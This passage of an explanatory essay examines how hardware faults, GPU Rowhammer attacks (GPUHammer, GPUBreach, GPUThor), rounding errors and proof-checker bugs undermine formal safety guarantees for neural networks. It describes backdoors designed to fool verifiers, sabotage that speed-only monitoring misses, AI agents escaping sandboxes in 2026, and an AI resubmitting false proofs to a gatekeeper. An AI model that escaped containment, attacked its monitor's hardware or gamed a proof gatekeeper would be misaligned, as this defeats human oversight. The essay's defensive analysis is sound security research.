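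In the worst case, a model trained on one defective machine scored zero on a reading-comprehension task, compared with 90.8 percent for the healthy machine's model, because the loss had jumped near the end of training. The same machine produced normal models for maths and science questions. The loss also jumped on two other machines during the reading task, but earlier, and training recovered.

These experiments may understate how often the machines made errors. Constant comparison kept the accelerators less busy, and one machine that rarely erred under close monitoring produced a wrong gradient at every step when the researchers checked it less often. However, the conditions were also unusually severe, because each model trained entirely on a defective machine, whereas large training jobs combine gradients from thousands of accelerators, most of them healthy.

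Later experiments at Amazon on 12 defective machines showed that the damage depends on how stable training is. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights. With a moderate rate, the worst final loss was only 0.17 percent above that on a healthy machine. With a rate ten times as high, training on one machine broke down. The high rate caused little trouble when training started from a model that had already been trained for 2,000 steps on a healthy machine, so the early phase seems especially vulnerable.

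The effect of a fault also depended on model size. One machine made no errors on the standard model but produced "not a number" values when training a model that used a much longer list of numbers for each token. Skipping the affected steps did not stop the run from failing. Limiting the size of individual gradients prevented the breakdown at the high learning rate in some settings, but it often made training on healthy machines slightly worse. None of the limits prevented the "not a number" failures.

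### Detecting and repeating a bad step

Altenbernd and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, instead flipped bits on a single GPU while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. They changed one input to a matrix multiplication and restored it immediately afterwards, so only the calculation was wrong. In their first tests, only flips in exponent bits noticeably affected the final loss.

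Faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, while faults in the backward pass did much more damage because they corrupted the gradient directly. The gradient's size, or norm, was normally about 2, but some faults raised it to 10^19 or infinity.

Developers usually limit the effect of large gradients by clipping. If the gradient's norm N exceeds a limit L, the program multiplies the whole gradient by L/N. This works when N is large but finite. If N is infinite, L/N is 0, and the program discards the whole batch's contribution to training. In a large training job, one faulty accelerator could therefore cancel the work of thousands of others for that step.

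Without clipping, the damage can be permanent. The widely used Adam optimiser changes each weight by approximately

η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of past gradients, v is a running average of their squares and ε is a tiny constant. A huge gradient can make v infinite. The whole expression is then 0, and since v never recovers, the affected weight stops learning. Altenbernd and colleagues saw training stall completely in this way after a single corrupted gradient.

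Their remedy looks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates, with jumps in the gradient as supporting evidence, and repeats any suspicious step. They tested it by injecting a fault about once every 100 steps, at points in the backward pass where it would do the most damage:

| Model size | Final loss without faults | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
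| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Each fault set training back 30 to 40 steps on average, and monitoring slowed training by about 1 percent. The fault rate was far above what operators report. In a shorter test with one fault per 1,000 steps, the final loss was no worse than without faults. However, the researchers switched the fault off while repeating a step, which made recovery easier than it would be on a defective chip, where the defect might corrupt the repeated step as well.

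Some harmful errors cause no obvious jump in the loss. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found such errors in queries and keys, the numbers that the attention step uses to calculate how relevant tokens are to one another. Faults there changed the loss only slightly at first but left some of the largest differences at the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps that faded. The tests used two small models and corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, so they show which errors last but not how much damage a typical fault would do.

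TrainSDC calculates the queries and keys twice, monitors other parts of the forward pass and protects gradients by temporarily rescaling them. For example, a gradient of 2^−20 has the bfloat16 exponent 107, or 01101011 in binary. The fifth bit from the right is 0, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the program first multiplies the gradient by 2^15, the exponent becomes 122, or 01111010. The fifth bit is now 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536, which does much less harm. The program reverses the scaling before updating the weights by dividing the gradient by 2^15. The top exponent bit is 0 in both cases, so this method does not protect against a flip there.

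Xia and colleagues compared their system, TrainSDC, with the Berlin remedy on two models with about a billion weights or fewer. When each fault corrupted only ten numbers, the Berlin remedy removed about 40 percent of the increase in the final loss, while TrainSDC removed almost all of it. The Berlin remedy also slowed training by 11 to 12 percent in this test, compared with the 1 percent that its developers measured. Xia and colleagues designed the test themselves, and it included only transient faults. A permanent defect could produce the same wrong queries twice, and comparing them would then not reveal it.

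### Proofs about weights and proofs about training

Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a neural network controlling a power grid never sends a command above a certain limit. One way is to prove, from the finished weights, that the network stays within the limit for every permitted input. The proof does not depend on how the developer obtained the weights. A hardware fault during training might produce a network that breaks the limit, but a sound verifier would not prove that network safe, so the developer may have to discard the model but would not get a false guarantee.

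Another way is to prove that a training procedure always produces a network that stays below the limit. This theorem applies to the trained weights only if the hardware runs without faults throughout training.

A developer might not notice a hardware fault during training. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, defective machines started with the same code and data as healthy ones and had almost the same loss throughout, yet finished with different weights. These weights might still have the desired property, but a proof about the training procedure could not establish that. The developer would need either evidence that the training ran correctly, for example from repeating it on other machines and comparing the weights, or a separate proof about the finished network.

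A proof about a network's finished weights remains valid even if hardware faults occurred during training. But like a proof about any other program, it still depends on the hardware that runs the network.

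## What has been shown about faults caused on purpose?

In a fault attack, an attacker deliberately causes faults in someone else's system. Since 2025, researchers have shown that software alone can cause such faults in some of the GPUs that run AI models. In their demonstrations, the attacker needs no physical access or special privileges, only the ability to run a program on the GPU.

### GPUHammer

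All of these attacks use Rowhammer, in which a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. The flipped bits may be in another user's data, which the program has no permission to read or change. Researchers disclosed the effect in 2014 and for the next decade studied it mainly in the memory of ordinary processors.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto were the first to produce such flips on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They found eight flips in the four areas of memory they tested, and a single flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 percent to 0.1 percent. All five image-recognition models in the experiment fell below 1 percent.

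Random faults rarely do this much harm. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, random faults lowered language models' performance by only about 2 percent on average. The two experiments used different kinds of model, so the figures are not directly comparable. The Toronto researchers were also looking for a harmful fault and needed only one. However, an operator would soon notice a classifier that is almost always wrong.

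The researchers told NVIDIA about the weakness in January 2025, and in July the company advised customers to turn on error-correcting codes (ECC). This was good advice at the time, because all eight flips were single errors, which ECC can correct. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25 percent of the memory and slows inference by up to 10 percent. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from several generations, and nobody was exploiting the weakness.

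The chip maker AMD published its own advisory, *GPUHammer* (2025), in December. It lists the company's product families with GDDR6 memory but does not report flips on any of them. It recommends ECC, which it says will either fix the corruption or report it. The Toronto researchers were more cautious, warning that a future attack with more flips might overwhelm ECC.

### Control of the whole computer

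In April 2026, researchers disclosed three further attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. While GPUHammer had damaged a model's data, the new attacks used flipped bits to gain access to other programs' memory, and from there to the computer that contains the GPU.

GDDRHammer and GeForge, by two teams working independently, each demonstrated an attack that could read and change the host computer's main memory. Andrew Kwong, who co-wrote GDDRHammer, called the result "complete compromise of the machine" in a statement in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. Both attacks needed the computer's IOMMU to be off, which is the default on many computers. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

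*GPUBreach* (2026), from the Toronto group, reports an attack that let an ordinary program take control of the entire system, even on a computer that nobody else was using. The attack worked even with the IOMMU on, because it also exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's driver software. The researchers also stole cryptographic keys from GPU memory.

In another demonstration, they tampered with the software that performs a model's calculations, and the accuracy of major image-recognition models fell from as much as 80 percent to roughly zero. Response times hardly changed, and University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* calls the sabotage "all but undetectable". Monitoring that checks only speed would be unlikely to detect it, but a few test images with known answers would reveal the drop in accuracy. The weights were intact, so checking them against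 a trusted copy would have found nothing wrong. However, a proof about the network's weights would no longer have applied, because the machine was not running the calculation that such a proof describes.

One of the listed assumptions in the proof of seL4, a verified operating system, is that no device with direct access to memory misbehaves. A GPU is such a device, and all three attacks used one to attack the host's memory. They show that someone can deliberately make this assumption false. They do not refute the proof, and none of the teams attacked seL4 itself.

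The Toronto group told NVIDIA, Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft about GPUBreach in November 2025, five months before the public disclosure. ECC stopped GPUBreach, as it had stopped GPUHammer. EGI SVG, which issues security advisories for a European network of research computing centres, recommended using ECC, keeping drivers up to date, tightening access control and not letting several users share a GPU.

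### Error correction defeated

In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported the first successful Rowhammer attacks on GPUs with ECC turned on. It also reported 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on GPUs had produced. The flips occurred on four NVIDIA workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000.

With ECC on, the researchers recorded 387 double errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and two triple errors that it "repaired" to the wrong value, according to CyberInsider. The double errors made an A6000 GPU reset about every two hours, and repeated errors could trigger a warning that the card needed replacing. The triple errors are worse for a safety guarantee because the program continues with corrupted data.

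The researchers also took full control of a host computer with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this result for all four cards, but Lin and colleagues demonstrated it only on the A6000. They conclude that NVIDIA's earlier recommendation to enable ECC is "insufficient and stronger defenses are needed". AMD's assurance that ECC will either fix or report corruption has the same weakness, although the researchers reported no tests on AMD cards.

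NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August, which OSG (2026), an organisation that supports shared computing for researchers in the United States, summarises in a notice to its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now alongside an active IOMMU, monitoring of memory errors and unexpected resets, and a review of who shares each GPU. It also recommends data-centre products for users who need higher assurance. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update cannot fully solve the problem.

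ECC is only a partial defence, and it works only if operators turn it on. While testing rented GPUs, Lin and colleagues found that one cloud provider had ECC turned off, and they notified the company. Monitoring can also miss errors, because an error that ECC repairs to the wrong value does not appear as an uncorrectable error.

A lasting solution would require different hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger codes that survive several flips in a word, integrity checks that detect altered data, and memory that counts how often a program accesses each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows in time. Nobody has yet measured the overhead of many of these defences on GPUs. For ordinary PCs, Antipov (2026) reported in October, in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense"), that AMD had slowed down DDR5 memory to protect against Rowhammer, although there had been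 no real incidents.

### Which memory is affected

The published demonstrations cover a limited set of NVIDIA cards:

| Memory type | Researchers produced flips on | Researchers found no flips on |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000; RTX 3060 | A10, L4, L40 and newer workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

GeForge reports 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, according to Schneier on Security. The A10 is from the same generation as the four workstation cards and also has GDDR6, so memory type alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable.

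The largest AI data centres mostly use accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and nobody in these studies produced a bit flip in HBM. The demonstrated danger is therefore greatest for AI that runs on workstation cards, which some cloud companies also rent out. EGI SVG lists the A100, H100 and B200 as "not affected" because they have HBM. The tests don't establish this, because Lin and colleagues could not tell whether the cards without flips are immune or just have better defences against the patterns they tried.

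There is even less evidence about newer memory. In April 2026, HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* described cards with GDDR7 as apparently safe. The Toronto group had explained in 2025 that GDDR7 and HBM3 chips contain their own ECC, which probably hides single flips, but that attacks causing several flips at once might get past it. Lin and colleagues note that the A100's ECC is no stronger than the kind they defeated, so the A100 is safe from this attack only if flips don't occur in its memory.

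People with physical access to secure chips have also caused faults in them deliberately, by means other than Rowhammer. *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) reports a recent case involving an NVIDIA card. A locked building helps against such attacks but not against Rowhammer.

### Random faults and chosen faults

Suppose a network's weights occupy 8 billion bits, and flipping any one of 80 particular bits would make the network violate its safety property. A random flip has a one in 100 million chance of hitting one of those 80. If random flips are also rare, an engineer can reasonably treat the danger from them as negligible, but an attacker who knows the 80 bits and can flip any of them will succeed every time.

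More generally, let p(f) be the probability of a fault f, and let b(f) be 1 if that fault breaks the property and 0 if it does not. If at most one fault occurs, the probability that a random fault breaks the property is

p(f₁) × b(f₁) + p(f₂) × b(f₂) + … ,

with one term for each possible fault. This is an average, and it can be tiny even if some faults are disastrous. Against an attacker, the relevant number is the largest b(f) among all the faults the attacker can cause. It is 0 only if none of them breaks the property, so a proof has to cover every one, however unlikely it would be by chance. An average-case bound has to become a worst-case one.

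A fault can make a model less safe without destroying its accuracy. Published work has found that changes to a language model's weights can degrade its safety training.

Real attackers have less freedom than the one in the example. On the first card, the Toronto researchers found eight flips, in places that depended on the physical chip. This count came from one attack on one card, so it was not an upper limit for all attacks. A year later, the same group could produce hundreds of times as many flips.

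An attack also undermines the assumption that faults are independent. Take a memory word of 72 bits, 64 for data and 8 for ECC, and suppose that each bit flips independently with a probability of one in a billion between two checks. There are 2,556 possible pairs of bits, so the probability of a double error is about 2,556 × (10^−9)^2, or 2.6 × 10^−15. There are 59,640 possible sets of three, so the probability of a triple error is about 59,640 × (10^−9)^3, or 6 × 10^−23. There would be one triple error for every 43 million double errors. In the GPUThor tests, there were two silent triple errors and 387 double errors. The calculation assumes that flips are rare and independent, but a program that keeps disturbing the same small area of memory makes flips common there and can cause several together.

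The same problem affects computers that check each other's results. If two computers each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of a certain error, both will make it once in a trillion times. But someone who can attack one may be able to attack the other in the same way, and then the probabilities cannot be multiplied.

Past incidents do not supply the missing probability. A fleet's record of random errors helps predict next month's errors because the physical causes will be much the same, but the number of attacks depends on what people decide to do and what they have learned since past attacks. Testing a chip before deployment has a similar limitation, since an attacker can wait until the test is over.

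A worst-case guarantee therefore needs a premise about what an attacker can do. One such premise is that at most one bit flips in any memory word, in which case ECC is a complete defence. This held for every flip that the Toronto group had observed on GPUs in 2025, but GPUThor caused more than one flip in a word on four cards. Another premise is that nobody hostile can run a program on the GPU. This depends on access and administration, and operators can enforce it by not sharing GPUs, though Saileshwar points out that a downloaded game or AI model could also carry an attack.

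A Rowhammer attack causes a physical fault using only an intended digital channel, reading memory, which is open to every program. This complicates Omohundro's distinction between physical attacks and attacks through intended digital channels. He thought proofs about software were enough against the second kind, but proofs about software that runs next to untrusted programs also need a model of the memory.

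The untrusted program may be the AI system itself. The Next Web notes that when an AI agent runs code in a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it, that code runs on the card. It also notes that agents escaped from sandboxes in the summer of 2026 without using a hardware flaw. A gatekeeper that checks only the AI's output is therefore much safer if it has its own processor and memory, which the AI's programs cannot reach.

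## Does a proof about a neural network hold on the machine that runs it?

Neural-network verifiers are programs that try to prove that a trained network, with its weights fixed, produces an acceptable output for every input in some range. The most studied property is robustness, which requires an image classifier to give the same label to a photograph and to every image that differs from it by no more than a small amount. There are far too many such images to test one by one.

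### Interval bounds

The simplest verifiers calculate the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. Suppose a small controller receives two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Two hidden neurons calculate h₁ and h₂, and an output neuron turns these into a command y:

```
h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
y  = h₁ + 0.5h₂
```

The specification is that y never exceeds 3. The verifier works forward from the inputs:

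| Quantity | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 2 |
| h₁ | 0 | 2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| y | 0 | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 |

This proves the specification for every pair of readings at once. The bound is higher than the true maximum of y, which is 2.5, because h₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 0, and h₂ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1. If the limit were 2.75, y would stay below it, but this method could not prove that.

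Verifiers that can miss a true property in this way are incomplete. Complete verifiers always find the answer given enough time, but for the most popular kinds of network the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers can handle networks of more than a million neurons for some properties, but that going beyond a few million remains difficult.

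Now suppose the controller stores its weights in bfloat16, and a fault flips the lowest exponent bit of the weight 2 in the first line, turning it into 4. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, h₁ is now 4, h₂ is 1 and the command is 4.5. The proof is still correct for the network with the weight 2, but the machine is now running a different network. Some methods can prove a property for a range of changed weights, but an ordinary verifier proves it only for one fixed set of weights.

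If the operators ran the verifier again on the faulty weights, it would find an upper bound of 5 and no longer prove the specification. They could also compare the weights in memory with the verified copy. If the weights were intact but a defective multiplier returned 4 for 2 × 1, the command would again be 4.5, and neither check would detect the fault.

### Rounding on healthy chips

A proof may not hold for the running network even when the hardware works perfectly. Most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while chips round the result of nearly every operation. Just above 256, for example, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. The order of the additions depends on the software and the chip, so two machines without faults can get different results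 from the same weights and input.

Rounding can also break a property that is true in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result. In 32-bit floating point, 15 gives 0.9375, but 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The chip rounds the sum 1 + x upward before dividing, which makes the result too small.

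Rounding error has a known limit, unlike the error from a hardware fault. When a healthy chip adds or multiplies two numbers and rounds to the nearest number it can represent, the result is the exact answer multiplied by (1 + δ), except in cases of overflow or results very close to zero. The absolute value of δ is at most a constant u, which is 2^−24 (about 0.000006 percent) in 32-bit floating point and 2^−8 (about 0.4 percent) in bfloat16. A verifier can include this limit in a proof without any data on defects or ageing.

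Many verifiers ignored rounding, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that this made some of their claims false. Jia and Rinard tested a complete verifier called MIPVerify on two image classifiers, each run in five standard ways on ordinary processors and GPUs. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image to which the running network gave a label that the verifier had ruled out. One fast method of calculation, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82, out of 64 attempts. The images were deliberately borderline, so these figures do not show how often the verifier is wrong about ordinary photographs.

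In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed networks to mislead the verifier MIPVerify. Such a network could pass verification and still contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A very small change to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected that other attacks were possible. They argued that verification should apply to the network as the machine computes it, whatever the order of the additions.

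*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes later backdoors that are triggered by the machine itself, through its order of summation or the precision of its arithmetic. Every sound verifier known to the designers of the published examples gave wrong results on them. Such a network could behave well on a developer's test machine and badly on a customer's machine. Its weights would be identical on both, so comparing them with the verified copy would not reveal the backdoor.

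Rounding seems to matter much less for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested three ordinary image classifiers with a formally verified program that certifies robustness in exact arithmetic. He found false certificates only for changes to the image of about 0.000002 or less, far below the usual limits of 0.141 to 0.3. At the usual limits, his search found none. When he altered the networks' weights to enlarge the rounding errors, at least 24 of 9,549 certificates were false for a network that reads handwritten digits, and at least 7.9 percent were false for one that recognises objects. The changes lowered the networks' accuracy by less than two percentage points. Rounding is therefore a small risk for a developer who trains a small network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic, but a more serious one for someone who accepts a verified network from a stranger.

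### Verifiers that allow for rounding

Murray also built a certifier that takes rounding into account. A classifier gives each possible label a score and chooses the highest. Let m be the lead of the winning label over a rival, and let L be a proved limit on how fast that lead can change as the image changes. In exact arithmetic, the label cannot change within a distance ε if

m > L × ε.

With a lead of 0.9, an L of 2 and an ε of 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 0.6, so the label is safe. Murray's version requires

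m > L × ε + E,

where E limits the total effect of rounding, both on the original image and on every image within the distance ε. If E is 0.1, the label is still certified. If E is 0.4, the certifier has to refuse, even though the label may in fact be safe.

The cost of the extra term is the number of images that the certifier must now refuse. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, a set of tools that includes two other methods designed to allow for rounding. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network labelled correctly and the certifier could also certify:

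| Test images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.4 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5 | 78.5 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 36.0 | 17.0 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 75.4 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 71.3 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

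The comparison favours ERAN in two ways. Murray modified ERAN to count less rounding than actually occurs, because the standard 32-bit version certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. ERAN also had to cover a smaller range of changes to each image. On CIFAR-10, Murray recovered part of the loss by measuring the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, which raised his result from 17.0 to 27.5 percent.

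Allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of images either tool could certify in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic neither tool could certify any. The possible rounding error in a sum grows roughly with the number of terms times the unit roundoff, u. The CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, and u is 2^−11 in the 16-bit format that Murray tested. The product is 1.5, so the limit on the error is larger than the numbers being added. Bfloat16 rounds even more coarsely.

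This is a serious restriction, because most large AI models run in 16 bits or fewer. Accelerators reduce the problem by adding up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, and Murray expects that modelling this higher-precision addition would make useful certificates possible. His theory also doesn't yet cover the smooth activation functions and residual connections that language models use.

The verifiers FMIPVerify and QNNVerifier also model floating-point arithmetic, but Murray notes that researchers have used them only on small networks. Several leading tools, such as α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, assume exact arithmetic.

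Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, since general software verifiers already model floating-point numbers. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 percent of cases and an incorrect one in 3 percent, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. The researchers could count these errors because they knew the right answers in advance. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that the standard benchmarks for neural-network verifiers lack such answers, so a false claim can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

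Engineers can also model a chip's rounding exactly instead of bounding it. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites open-source models that reproduce, bit for bit, every matrix instruction on ten generations of NVIDIA and AMD accelerators. A verifier based on such a model could in principle remove the rounding gap for a particular chip. But the model would describe a chip that works correctly, so a proof based on it would not cover hardware faults.

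### Faults in proof checkers

A hardware fault could also affect the program that checks a proof. Such a program can use very few rules. The proof system HOL Light, which Hales describes in *Formal Proof*, has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms.

If a proof is valid, a fault may crash the checker or make it reject the proof, but the theorem is still true. A fault can make the checker accept a false theorem only if the proof contains an invalid step and the fault hides that step. This coincidence is unlikely, and a second check on another machine makes it far less likely if the two machines' faults are independent. Tegmark and Omohundro's premise that the checking hardware is reliable is therefore safest for a proof that people can check without time pressure.

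There seems to be no published case of a hardware fault making a formal proof checker accept a false proof. The closest documented incident comes from an exhaustive computer search that Clement Lam and colleagues completed in 1988, which showed that a geometric structure called a projective plane of order ten does not exist. Part of the search ran for months on a CRAY-1A supercomputer, which reportedly had an undetected memory error about once every 1,000 hours. In *Is This Really the End?*, Lam estimated that two or three such errors had occurred. The team found one by chance when they reran some cases after a hardware problem and got a different count for one case.

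An error could have made the program skip the branch that contained a solution. Lam argued that such an error was extremely unlikely to have changed the conclusion. If the structure existed, the search could have found it from 24,675 starting points. Even if all of these were equivalent to the same one of the half million cases the program examined, three random errors would have only about a six-in-a-million chance of affecting that case.

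The search left no proof that others could check step by step. *Can We Trust the Machine?* (Bright, 2026) describes a later solution that produced one. A general-purpose logic solver repeated the search and recorded its deductions in a proof of about 120 terabytes, which a simpler program then verified. The solver confirmed the result but found discrepancies in the details of both earlier searches. Bright does not attribute the discrepancies to hardware, and notes that optimised code is hard to write without bugs.

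Verifying that proof took 3.8 years of computing, or about 33,000 hours. At the CRAY-1A's error rate, a run that long would have about 33 undetected memory errors. A modern computer with ECC should have far fewer, but even a simple checker can run long enough for rare faults to matter.

Software bugs in proof checkers are a more immediate danger. The proof system Lean (2026) has a small core program, or kernel, that checks every proof, and other programmers have written independent kernels in several languages. If two kernels disagree, at least one has a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers. The official kernel wrongly accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, also accepted it because of an unrelated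 bug.

The developers fixed the official kernel an hour after receiving a bug report, and nanoda's programmers had already fixed theirs. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its programmers had copied that part of the design. According to Lean's release notes, the bug also affected comparator, a tool that rechecks a proof separately from the program that built it. Comparator used only the official kernel, according to an earlier version of Lean's manual. Repeating a check on another machine protects against a random hardware fault, but protecting against a bug requires a checker with separately written code.

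A gatekeeper that checks proofs continuously is more exposed than someone who checks a single theorem. If it receives N proofs, a fraction q of them are false and a fault makes it accept a false proof with probability r, the expected number of false acceptances is

N × q × r.

If r is one in a billion, the gatekeeper has a one in a billion chance of accepting a single false proof. Suppose it checks 1,000 proofs a second and one in 100 is false. It then receives about 315 million false proofs a year and can expect to accept one about every three years. A defective processor could accept false proofs much more often, because its r may be far above the average and it may repeat the same mistake. The AI system can also resubmit a false proof after a rejection, which raises N and q.

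Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* describes a proof-checking service that handles a very large volume of Lean queries on the cheapest cloud machines available, which the provider can reclaim at any time. This is sensible for mathematics, because anyone can recheck a finished proof before relying on it. But a gatekeeper for a power grid would have to finish any second check before releasing a command, because a later recheck could not prevent a blackout the command had already caused.

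## Can a proof allow for hardware faults?

An ordinary proof establishes that a property P holds if the machine behaves exactly as modeled. A proof can also start from a weaker premise and establish that P holds despite any k faults of type T, where k and T are defined in the fault model. In error-correcting memory, for example, the decoder provably returns the original data as long as no more than one bit in each word has flipped.

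A theorem of this kind does not hold for most programs as written, including Hoare's division program. Programmers can add redundancy or settle for a proof about how often the result is right.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann's 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed that a reliable computer can be built from unreliable parts. The lectures describe machines made of simple parts. Each time a part operates, it gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of every other error.

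Without any countermeasure, errors build up until the output is worthless. Suppose a machine stores a bit by passing it through the same part again and again. After s cycles, the probability that the bit is still right is

1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2ε)^s.

If ε is 0.5 percent, the bit has a 68 percent chance of being right after 100 cycles. After 1,000 cycles the chance is practically 50 percent, so the memory holds practically no information. As Gács (1986) wrote, information decays wherever a computation stores it, so the machine has to maintain it actively.

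Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and take the majority of their outputs. The part that takes the majority is as unreliable as the rest. If each copy is independently wrong with probability η, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³).

The last bracket is the probability that at least two of the three copies are wrong, and the other terms account for the majority part's own errors. Suppose ε is 1 percent and the copies are wrong 10 percent of the time. One round of voting lowers the error rate to 3.7 percent, a second to 1.4 percent and a third to 1.1 percent, after which it levels off at about 1.03 percent. If ε is more than one in six, repeated voting makes the output steadily worse until it is no better than a coin toss.

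The voted result can never be more reliable than the last part, because that part produces the output. To get past this limit, von Neumann sent each signal along a bundle of N wires and read it as a 1 if at least 93 percent of them carried a 1, and as a 0 if at most 7 percent did. If each part's probability of failing, ε, is below about 1.07 percent, adding enough wires can make the probability of a malfunction arbitrarily small. With ε at 0.5 percent, a step fails about 3 percent of the time with 1,000 wires, but less than once in 10^18 steps with 20,000.

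This was more a proof of possibility than a practical design. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 wires in place of each single wire to run for eight hours between errors. An alternative construction that repeatedly tripled the circuit would need about 2 × 10^76 parts for a calculation 160 steps long.

The parts of a modern chip fail far less than 1 percent of the time, so the threshold is easy to meet, but it is harder to ensure that failures are independent. Von Neumann acknowledged that it would be more realistic to let malfunctions depend on one another, but he made the simpler assumption that they don't. His model also leaves out faulty wires and permanent defects. If three copies of a calculation use the same broken multiplier, all three may return the same wrong number, and a majority vote would not correct it. An attacker can also cause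 related errors.

### Programs that provably detect a fault

A program can also guard against hardware faults by doing each calculation twice and comparing the results. If a particle strike changes one copy of 6 × 7 from 42 to 43, the comparison fails and the program can stop before it sends the number anywhere. But such code is difficult to write correctly, partly because a compiler may merge the repeated calculations to save time, which removes the protection.

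In *Reasoning about Software in the Presence of Transient Faults*, Perry (2008) developed the first techniques for proving that executable code tolerates faults. The techniques use a typed assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions but attaches labels, called types, to values. The code keeps two copies of a calculation, and the types record which copy each value belongs to, so a checker can reject a program in which one fault could corrupt both copies unnoticed. The checker examines the code after the compiler has finished, so nobody has to trust the compiler to keep both copies.

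A theorem about Perry's core language, TAL-FT, shows that if a single fault occurs, any program that passes the check will detect it before it can affect the program's observable behaviour. An extended version adds features that real compilers need, such as allocating memory while the program runs. A separate language deals with faults that make the processor jump to the wrong place in the program. It guarantees that the program detects the fault before leaving the first block it wrongly enters, where a block is a stretch of instructions that the processor runs from start to finish.

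The theorem covers a single transient fault. It would not cover the defective core at Facebook, which gave the same wrong answer every time, so both copies would have matched. The theorem also depends on the hardware, because each language is for a particular kind of machine, and TAL-FT's scheme combines software with hardware support.

Detecting faults is enough to prove a property such as "the controller never sends a corrupted command", but not that the controller sends a command in time, because the program may have to stop when it detects a fault. Detection suits a gatekeeper, which can reject a plan whenever its own calculation looks suspicious. The proof also doesn't depend on what the program calculates, so it avoids the difficulty of analysing a neural network's weights.

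### Programs with a proved error rate

Some programs can tolerate an occasional wrong result. Carbin and colleagues introduced the programming language Rely in 2013 for developers who want to run such programs on hardware that is cheaper or more energy-efficient but makes errors. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability For Programs that Execute on Unreliable Hardware* explains how Rely's analysis proves a lower bound on the probability that a result is correct.

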